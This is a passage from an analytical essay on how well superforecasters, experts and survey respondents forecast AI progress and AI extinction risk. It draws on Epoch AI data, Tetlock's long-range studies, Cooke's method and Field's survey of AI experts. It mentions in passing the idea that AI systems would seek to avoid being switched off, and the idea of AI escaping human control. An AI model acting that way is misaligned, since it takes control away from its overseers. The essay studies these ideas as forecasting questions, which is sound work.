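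Most respondents were much more worried than the superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, about three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad effect on humanity. Such an effect need not mean extinction, so these answers are not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and half the respondents expected it by 2030. Although 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less.

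The table shows the median forecasts and what happened. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had surprisingly strong results, so some starting values changed while people were still answering. The last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the outcome, out of the 111 to 149 who gave a valid range for each question. If people had judged their uncertainty well, this share would have been about 80%.

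| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
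| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the share of ranges in that row may be based on the older figure.

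The respondents did well on most of the benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggested that some respondents thought Cybench was hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their systems look dangerous.

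Their biggest error was about revenue, which turned out to be nearly twice the median forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

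Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three increases as having happened. The average Brier score for these medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that AI would devise truly new threats but did not expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

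A group with high estimates of AI risk was good at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead but still underestimated AI's revenue and its potential to help people make weapons. Evidently, people who think AI is dangerous can underestimate it too.

Comparing the survey's respondents with the superforecasters would not be a fair test of whether worried forecasters are more accurate. The survey's respondents made one-year forecasts two years after ChatGPT came out, while the superforecasters finished before its release and had to forecast up to nearly three years ahead. Recent information made a large difference even within the survey. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was announced was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high.

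### Did views about AI affect accuracy in the survey?

Comparing respondents with one another avoids this problem, because they answered the same questions at around the same time. Epoch AI split them into two groups by when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and scored their benchmark forecasts, with higher scores being better. Those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. This difference was tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. It was also not statistically significant (p = 0.39), meaning that if the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this big 39% of the time.

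Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict faster progress on the benchmarks. This gave them no advantage in 2025, because the overall median was already close to the actual results on several benchmarks and too high on one. In the 2022 tournament, all four AI achievements exceeded expectations, so anyone more optimistic about AI progress would have scored better on them. Which views appear most accurate can therefore depend heavily on what everyone else expected at the time.

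Timelines are also an imperfect guide to people's views about risk. Someone may expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe. Someone else may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that this is good evidence of when AI will be able to replace human workers. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey and expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Testing benchmark forecasts would not necessarily show which of them was right.

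The survey allows a direct comparison of accuracy by risk estimate, since it asked how likely an extremely negative outcome was. Binksmith and colleagues said the background questions would help them see who forecast best, including whether people with high or low risk estimates did better. In May 2025 they published charts of each risk group's predictions, but most outcomes were still unknown. Epoch AI's later analysis compares accuracy by timeline, not by risk. If everyone had answered, a comparison by risk would include roughly 316 respondents who put the risk above 10% and 105 who put it lower. The margin of error on the difference would be about 0.22 standard deviations, small enough to detect a moderate difference in accuracy.

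Self-selection would still make the result hard to generalise. AI Digest recruited people through its Twitter account, mailing list and networks. Several well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have attracted their followers. Few people with no interest in AI would have heard of the survey or completed it.

This kind of recruitment can even make worried respondents seem less accurate when, in the wider population, worry about AI has nothing to do with forecasting skill. Suppose people join the survey either because they are keen forecasters or because they are worried. Most of the unworried respondents will then be keen forecasters, but many of the worried ones won't be.

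### Samotsvety

Self-selection also complicates the case of Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record in public forecasting competitions. The team gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters did. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared Samotsvety's 13 forecasters with the 88 superforecasters who had estimated the risk of extinction from AI. One commenter thought the gap was large enough to suggest that the groups would disagree substantially if they answered the same question. But because the groups had answered different questions, the commenter expected it to be hard to tell how much of the gap was real disagreement.

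Samotsvety's estimates show that people with excellent track records can be very worried about AI. This weakens any argument that 0.38% is just what good forecasters believe after careful thought. But 13 people who chose to work together are likely to share sources, methods and interests, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 13 forecasters picked at random. The tournament's superforecasters are a larger group, but they also volunteered, and many of them knew one another. Researchers who wanted to find out what accurate forecasters in general think about AI risk would need to invite people based only on their scores, persuade nearly all of them to take part and ask everyone the same questions.

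## Whether skill over months carries over to decades and rare events

Such a survey would show what accurate forecasters believe about AI risk, but not whether their accuracy extends to it. Superforecasters earned the name on questions that were mostly about politics and had answers within months. The question of extinction from AI by 2100 is about technology, covers most of a century and concerns an event that has never happened. People who trust the 0.38% because of the superforecasters' record assume that their skill carries over to this question, while people who distrust it because superforecasters underestimated AI progress assume that those errors carry over.

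### Forecasts over decades

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and commissioned a new study. He concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and had little incentive to be right, and their forecasts often couldn't be compared with those of a simple rule. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these faults, but most of its forecasts were for only one to six months ahead.

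The 2022 tournament should eventually provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would directly test whether the same people stay accurate over longer periods. The 2050 comparison is more than twenty years away.

Public forecasting websites already have a lot of data, though mostly on shorter questions. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known. On any single question, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones. But forecasts on longer-running questions were no less accurate than those on short ones, and on PredictionBook they were slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that long questions are more often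 about unlikely changes that don't happen, which makes low forecasts look accurate.

These results don't settle whether skill on short questions carries over to long ones. For Metaculus, niplav could see only the community's combined forecast, and so couldn't check whether the same people did well on both. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also reports that only eight questions on the site could be scored on forecasts made five years before the answer was known.

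A follow-up by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that forecasters on both sites tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be yes, and that this bias seemed to grow with the time remaining. If the same were true of extinction, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be too high. But they underestimated the chance of AI achievements, so it would be risky to apply a correction from one set of questions to another.

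The best evidence on long horizons comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, before the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them after 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of a list of countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The researchers compared experts, defined as people who had studied the subject professionally, with well-educated generalists.

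The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from always forecasting the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Known-frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
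| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both groups became less accurate with time, but even at 25 years they did better than the rule. The nuclear experts were also still more accurate than the non-experts. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that openly became nuclear powers within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 52%. For the other countries, the experts gave 9% and the non-experts 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts at any horizon.

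Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts could draw on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when borders will move. AI risk seems to involve both kinds of question, since it depends partly on how AI systems work and partly on how governments and companies respond to them.

This study offers some support for the critics of the 0.38%. People who were more accurate about nuclear weapons at five years were still more accurate at 25, so a forecasting record may still predict accuracy over a longer horizon if the subject stays the same. If so, a poor three-year record on AI is better evidence of how accurate someone's AI forecasts for 2100 will be than a good record on elections. But the support is weak, because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and a few correct forecasts could explain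 much of the experts' lead. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and none of the participants had been selected as superforecasters.

Long horizons also create an arithmetical problem. If an event has the same probability f every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63.4% over a century. People often don't raise their estimates this quickly for longer periods. In the study, most forecasters who estimated a risk of 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than compounding implies.

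The superforecasters' medians for AI extinction don't show this pattern. They gave 0.0001% by 2030, which at a constant yearly risk would imply only about 0.001% by 2100. Their median for 2100 was nearly 400 times higher than that, so they evidently expected the yearly risk to rise. They may still have expected too small a rise, but a failure to add up the risk over the years doesn't explain their low estimate.

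### General and subject-specific skill

Forecasting ability is partly general. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. AI Impacts' review of this research, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, had more open-minded styles of thinking, and spent longer on their forecasts. Intelligence and open-mindedness should help with any subject, but political knowledge is of limited use for predicting how well a language model will do at mathematics.

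Superforecasters also do well on tasks other than forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave them laboratory tests of whether their judgements were consistent, distinguished between different cases and followed the rules of logic and probability. The superforecasters matched or beat both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This is a reason to expect them to make fewer careless errors on an unfamiliar subject, though they may still not know which facts are important.

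Tetlock found a correlation of 0.39 between political experts' calibration inside and outside their speciality, which gives a rough idea of how much skill transfers between subjects. If the relationship is linear, an expert two standard deviations better than average inside their speciality should be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average outside it (2 × 0.39). Those experts were moving from one political topic to another over similar periods, so skill probably transfers less from forecasting next spring's elections to forecasting AI in 2100.

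The 2022 tournament is consistent with this. The superforecasters' general skill seems to have made up for their lack of specialist knowledge on many questions, but not on the questions about AI.

### Very small probabilities

Even a forecaster with the right knowledge and a long horizon of proven accuracy might be unable to tell a 0.4% chance from a 3% chance. Nor will the outcome reveal who was right. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave extinction 0.4% will have given survival 99.6%, and someone who gave extinction 3% will have given survival 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the first forecast over the second, is:

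99.6 ÷ 97 = 1.027

Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible would raise the lower one's credibility from 50% to 50.7%. It would take about 87 independent results of this strength to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. Researchers could gather that many by asking about many unlikely events, but they would then be assuming that skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction.

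A good record on rare events can depend on whether a single event happens. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. The experts scored better because nobody used one. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from a single run of history whether the experts were right about the risk or the world was lucky.

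The experts' better record would not have helped anyone choose between the two groups' longer-term estimates either, because those estimates were nearly the same. The experts gave 29% for the next 50 years and 40% for the next century, and the others gave 30% and 42%.

How researchers ask about extinction risk can affect the estimates far more than whom they ask. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute gave examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

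Critics suggested that asking for percentages, which people mostly use for reasonably likely events, might also have distorted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament, because many experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median of 0.38% a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

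The lower answers are not necessarily better, because examples of extremely rare events may pull estimates down just as percentages pull them up. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. But it does show that the 0.38% could plausibly be off by much more than the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts. It could also be too high, whereas the superforecasters' misses on AI progress suggest that it is too low.

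Tournament participants' estimates differed almost as widely as those in these two surveys. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) examined 163 answers about AI extinction from superforecasters and experts. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was equivalent to a risk of about one in a million by 2100, and the 95th percentile to about 37%.

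Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo supposed that these participants meant an extremely small number. The median is a sensible way to combine such answers because it stays the same whether someone writes zero or one in a billion. Other methods give very different results. When Grilo left out the zeros, the ordinary average of the yearly risk was 0.12%, about 22 times the geometric mean, which gives tiny answers much more influence.

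### Cooke's method

Some risk analysts already weight experts by their records, under much stricter conditions than those in the debate about superforecasters. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known procedure, often called the classical model. Experts answer the question of interest along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

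The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the true answers would be if the expert's percentiles were correct, and informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and can give zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten test questions and four of the true values are above the forecaster's 95th percentiles. If those percentiles were right and the questions independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The forecaster would have almost no influence on the final estimate, however good their reputation.

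Colson and Cooke (2017) checked this approach in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, using 33 professional studies. They calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and tested them on the remaining 20%. On a measure that combined accuracy and informativeness, the weighted forecasts beat equal weighting in 26 studies. The benefit came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting had better statistical accuracy on the remaining questions.

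This is good evidence that performance carries over between similar questions in the same study. It can't show that performance carries over to the question of interest, because in most studies nobody learns its answer. Practitioners therefore advise using at least about ten test questions from the experts' own field, as similar as possible to the question of interest.

Neither of the superforecasters' records meets this standard. Their geopolitical record covers many questions, but none on the relevant subject. Their AI record has only four resolved questions, all about what AI can achieve rather than the harm it causes. Cooke's method is also designed for uncertain quantities, such as the strength of a dam, not for the probability of a single unprecedented event.

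### Whether an unreliable average is better than one's own opinion

Dickens goes further and concludes that no published aggregate of extinction forecasts is reliable, although on most other subjects he believes the combined forecast on a site such as Metaculus. His argument relies partly on Muehlhauser's review and niplav's analysis. He summarises the latter as showing that Metaculus forecasts are less accurate over longer durations. That is true of forecasts on the same question, but not of long questions compared with short ones.

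Dickens also argues that the forecasts contradict one another. Metaculus users gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, but answers to a series of linked questions on the same site implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, depending on how the site combined them. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116. Dickens suspects that people answer such questions carelessly. Metaculus users have little reason to try hard, and some have joked about forecasting low because nobody will score them if everyone is dead.

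The contradiction between Metaculus's forecasts is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that a 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive. By then the site's forecasts were 3.5% for such a collapse and 0.5% for extinction, which are consistent if one in seven such collapses kills everyone.

Dickens concludes that he trusts his own estimates more than any of the aggregates, but most of his criticisms apply to private judgement too. He has no record of accurate forecasts over eighty years either, and he describes his own probabilities as "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed". In the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, averaged forecasts beat most individuals at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. The researchers think this is because individual errors over such a long period are largely random, so many cancel out.

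Karger made a more practical defence of imperfect forecasts in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. He said that policymakers who debate AI risk already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. Published numbers at least give people a common starting point and let them explain where they disagree. This is a good reason to collect the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on the tournament, compares the tournament's long-range answers to opinion polls, which can be useful without predicting anything.

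Readers must still decide whose forecasts to average. Someone who knows of a strong argument that the group overlooked may reasonably depart from the group's estimate. But they need such an argument, because the aggregate's weaknesses alone don't make one person's guess more accurate.

### The same standard for both records

If skill on near-term questions barely transfers to forecasting extinction, the superforecasters' misses on AI are only a weak reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate, and their success in geopolitics is only a weak reason to trust it. Someone who dismisses the misses because three-year benchmark forecasts are nothing like forecasting extinction by 2100 should also dismiss success at six-month forecasts about elections. Track records then give no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, and neither does the near-zero correlation between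 accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament.

The symmetry isn't perfect, because the two records differ in size and relevance. The AI record is closer in subject to the extinction question and covers a somewhat longer period, but it consists of a handful of related results, while the geopolitical record is much larger. A defender of the low estimates could also argue that AI extinction depends heavily on wars, regulation and the behaviour of governments, so skill in geopolitics is more relevant than skill in predicting test scores. This would be a coherent reason to give the successes more weight than the failures, but it needs evidence, and the tournament's results so far don't provide any.

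Critics of the low extinction estimates can't dismiss superforecasters' geopolitical record by arguing that skill doesn't carry over to extinction risk, and then treat the underestimates of AI progress as proof that the extinction estimates are too low. To give those underestimates more weight than the general transfer of skill between subjects justifies, critics would have to identify something specific that lowered the forecasts of both AI progress and extinction risk, such as a habit of expecting the world to change slowly.

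## Shared causes of cautious capability forecasts and low extinction estimates

If a habit of expecting the world to change slowly made superforecasters doubt both that AI would soon reach gold-medal standard in mathematics and that it could kill nearly everyone, the two doubts would have a common cause. AI's reaching that standard would then count against both. If the doubts had separate causes, it would be poor evidence about extinction.

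### How to recognise a common cause

If a common cause produces both cautious capability forecasts and low extinction estimates, researchers should find that forecasters who expected slower AI progress also tend to give lower extinction estimates. They should also find that this link disappears when they compare only people who are similar with respect to the suspected cause.

The table gives an invented example with 200 forecasters, half of whom are wary of hype about new technology.

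| Forecasters | Expect slow AI progress | Of those, low extinction estimate | Expect fast AI progress | Of those, low extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of hype | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Not wary | 20 | 5 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

Across the whole group, people who expect slow progress are much more likely to give a low extinction estimate. But among people who are equally wary of hype, those who expect slow progress are no more likely than the others to give a low estimate, so wariness of hype accounts for the entire link.

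If the cause is the only connection between the two judgements, and the relationships are linear, the strength of the link follows from a simple product:

correlation between the two judgements = correlation of the cause with the first × correlation of the cause with the second

Even a shared cause with a fairly strong influence on both judgements therefore produces only a modest correlation between them. If the cause correlated at 0.6 with one judgement and 0.5 with the other, it would produce a correlation of 0.30 between the two, which a study of 100 people would usually detect if it measured both well. The tournament's participants answered both kinds of question, so the Forecasting Research Institute could look for this correlation by comparing each person's forecasts of AI progress with their extinction estimate.

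Finding no correlation between superforecasters' AI progress forecasts and their extinction estimates would not rule out a shared cause. If nearly all of them had the same habit, it could lower both sets of estimates without making them correlate. Researchers would need to include people without the habit. Domain experts are an obvious comparison group, and they gave higher figures than the superforecasters for both AI progress and extinction. But the two groups differ in so many ways that this result fits almost any explanation.

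### Base rates and the status quo

Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust for the details of the case. This could lower their estimates of both AI progress and extinction risk, because most technologies improve gradually and nothing has ever wiped out humanity.

The tournament's written arguments contain this reasoning about extinction. Each team summarised its members' arguments, and the Forecasting Research Institute published extracts. One team thought that killing nearly everyone would be very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

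But superforecasters can't have relied on history alone. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was nearly ninety times their median for extinction from natural causes, and they thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their forecasts for catastrophes do fit a preference for dangers with a history, since they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe.

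Base rates don't automatically favour slow AI progress. A forecaster can use past data to predict that a benchmark score will stay where it is or that it will keep rising at its recent pace. Reliance on the past explains superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress only if they assumed scores would stay flat or expected the recent rise to slow.

Researchers could test whether base-rate reasoning explains both sets of forecasts by identifying which participants used it in their written explanations. If those participants did not predict both slower AI progress and a lower extinction risk than the others did, base-rate reasoning would not be the common cause.

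### Suspicion of hype

There is better evidence for a more specific habit of suspecting that enthusiasts exaggerate what new technology will do. McCluskey, the superforecaster who found his colleagues' arguments against AI risk weak, wrote that many of them mistook recent progress in AI for the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through newspaper headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with AI always seeming to be about 30 years away. Sceptics also pointed out that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had raised economic growth less than people had predicted, and inferred that those who predict the biggest effects from a new technology are usually wrong.

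This rule of thumb would lower both estimates, since it counts against claims that AI will soon master difficult mathematics or become powerful enough to threaten humanity. It also encourages forecasters to distrust the people who make these claims. In the extracts about extinction, one team noted that AI had missed predicted milestones before, and another argued for giving less weight to people who expect AGI soon. Two members of the second team also wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, because they thought he was overconfident and had often been wrong.

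These extracts are unusually direct evidence for a common cause, because they show forecasters using AI's record of falling short of predictions to answer a question about extinction. They don't show how much the argument affected anyone's estimate, or whether superforecasters used it more than experts did. The teams had also heard evidence that the pattern was changing. In 2022, one team noted that progress in particular areas of AI was often ahead of expert predictions.

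McCluskey's account has limits. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and he was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, so he may have remembered his opponents' weakest arguments best. He also complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. If so, he may never have heard his opponents' best arguments. Another participant agreed that the format worked badly for deep disagreements about AI, but thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

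### The test from climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected too much progress in two climate technologies, hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that their underestimates of AI progress don't come from pessimism about all new technology.

The domain experts were even more optimistic. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on the two climate technologies and all four AI achievements. Consistent caution would produce this pattern. Their lower forecasts were more accurate where technology fell short of expectations and less accurate where it advanced faster than everyone expected.

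The agreement among all six comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. The rapid improvement of language models may explain all four AI results, and the two climate results may also share a cause, which would leave only two independent comparisons. The pattern could also reflect a bias among the experts, if specialists are usually too optimistic about their own field.

If superforecasters are consistently cautious, the climate results make it harder to call that caution a defect. It may improve their forecasts in most fields and fail in a few. Their extinction estimate is more likely to be too low if the danger from AI follows the pattern of AI progress, which outran the forecasts, than if it follows that of carbon capture, which fell far short of them. More capable AI systems would presumably be more dangerous, which supports the comparison with AI progress. But an AI system trying to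 kill everyone would also have to build or control things in the physical world, where cost and logistics often cause delays.

### Knowledge of machine learning and of alignment

Superforecasters may also have known too little about AI. Knowledge of machine learning should help people predict benchmark scores, while knowledge of the arguments about alignment is more likely to change their estimates of extinction risk. Ignorance could be a common cause of both forecasts only if people who lack one kind of knowledge usually lack the other.

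McCluskey describes a technical misunderstanding by one participant, who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey told him about the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of cause and effect, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other doubts of this kind that the two of them never got to discuss.

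The best evidence on alignment comes from a survey of a different group, 111 AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked them how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research and whether they agreed with various statements about risk. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off.

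Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI (correlation −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

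A correlation of −0.23 is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With a sample of 111, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those with an interest in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The correlation also doesn't show that ignorance makes people less worried, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment and learn its vocabulary than people who find the subject far-fetched.

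Occupation could also produce much of the link. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme through which Field carried out the study. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. These figures imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If being a safety researcher had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, occupation alone would produce:

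−0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20

This is nearly all of the correlation that Field found. The figure of 0.5 is only an assumption, but Field's data could settle the question. If the correlation remained among academics alone, the presence of safety researchers could not explain it.

Field also tested whether reading about the subject changed people's minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Since the passages took less than five minutes to read, the result is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

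Participants in the 2022 tournament had far more exposure to the arguments, yet months of discussion barely changed the superforecasters' estimates. This makes it less likely that their estimates were low simply because nobody had explained the danger to them. McCluskey's complaint about the format leaves room for doubt, because they may have heard the arguments among 59 topics without understanding them.

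Field's most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar than others with machine learning concepts, so technical knowledge and knowledge of alignment evidently don't always go together. A superforecaster could have lacked both, but then their underestimates of AI progress would reveal the lack of technical knowledge, while their low extinction estimate might reflect the lack of alignment knowledge.

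### Narrow skill and general intelligence

People can also expect AI to do well on tests without believing it is becoming generally intelligent. One team in the tournament wrote that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". Others thought AGI would require a breakthrough beyond deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

The belief that benchmarks measure only narrow skill would lower someone's extinction estimate, but it doesn't easily explain why superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores. A test of narrow skill should be easier for AI to pass, so a forecaster who held this belief could have predicted excellent scores and very little danger.

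The tournament's first report gives some support to this explanation of the low extinction estimates. It concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow. Consistent with this, the two groups forecast similar benchmark scores for 2030. Because their extinction estimates still differed eightfold, they probably disagreed more about what high scores would mean than about when AI would reach them.

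The similarity between the two groups' forecasts may be partly misleading. If both groups expected scores near the maximum by 2030, their forecasts had little room to differ. Participants could also copy one another, which would bring the groups' numbers together without real agreement. A biology expert later wrote that, having little to contribute on AI, they had gone along with everyone else's predictions.

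On average, the experts gave AI a 24.6% chance of reaching the levels it had reached by mid-2025, while the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. In odds, that is about 0.33 to 1 compared with 0.11 to 1, a threefold difference. The groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, so caution about AI progress could explain part of that gap, but not all of it.

The Olympiad result is harder to dismiss as narrow skill. Superforecasters had thought it the least likely of the four achievements, perhaps because solving new problems seemed to require genuine reasoning. Anyone who believed in 2022 that the contest required such reasoning must now either accept that AI is capable of it or explain why the contest was a worse test of reasoning than they had thought.

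In Field's survey, doubts about AGI and lack of concern about AI tended to go together. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table shows each occupation's average agreement with four statements, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
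| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field distinguishes people who see AI as a controllable tool from people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. These outlooks could influence both capability forecasts and extinction estimates, since someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software may doubt both that it will match human scientists and that it could escape human control. However, the table compares occupations, so it can't show whether the same individuals held both beliefs. One of the occupations also included only a handful of people.

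People can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still take catastrophic risks seriously. In Field's survey, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the respondents therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI.

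### Long timelines

A forecast that AGI will arrive late in the century directly lowers the extinction estimate, because AGI would have less time to cause extinction before 2100. This is not strictly a common cause of the two forecasts, but it would strengthen the case for discounting the low risk estimates, since anyone who corrected the timeline would also have to revise the estimate of risk.

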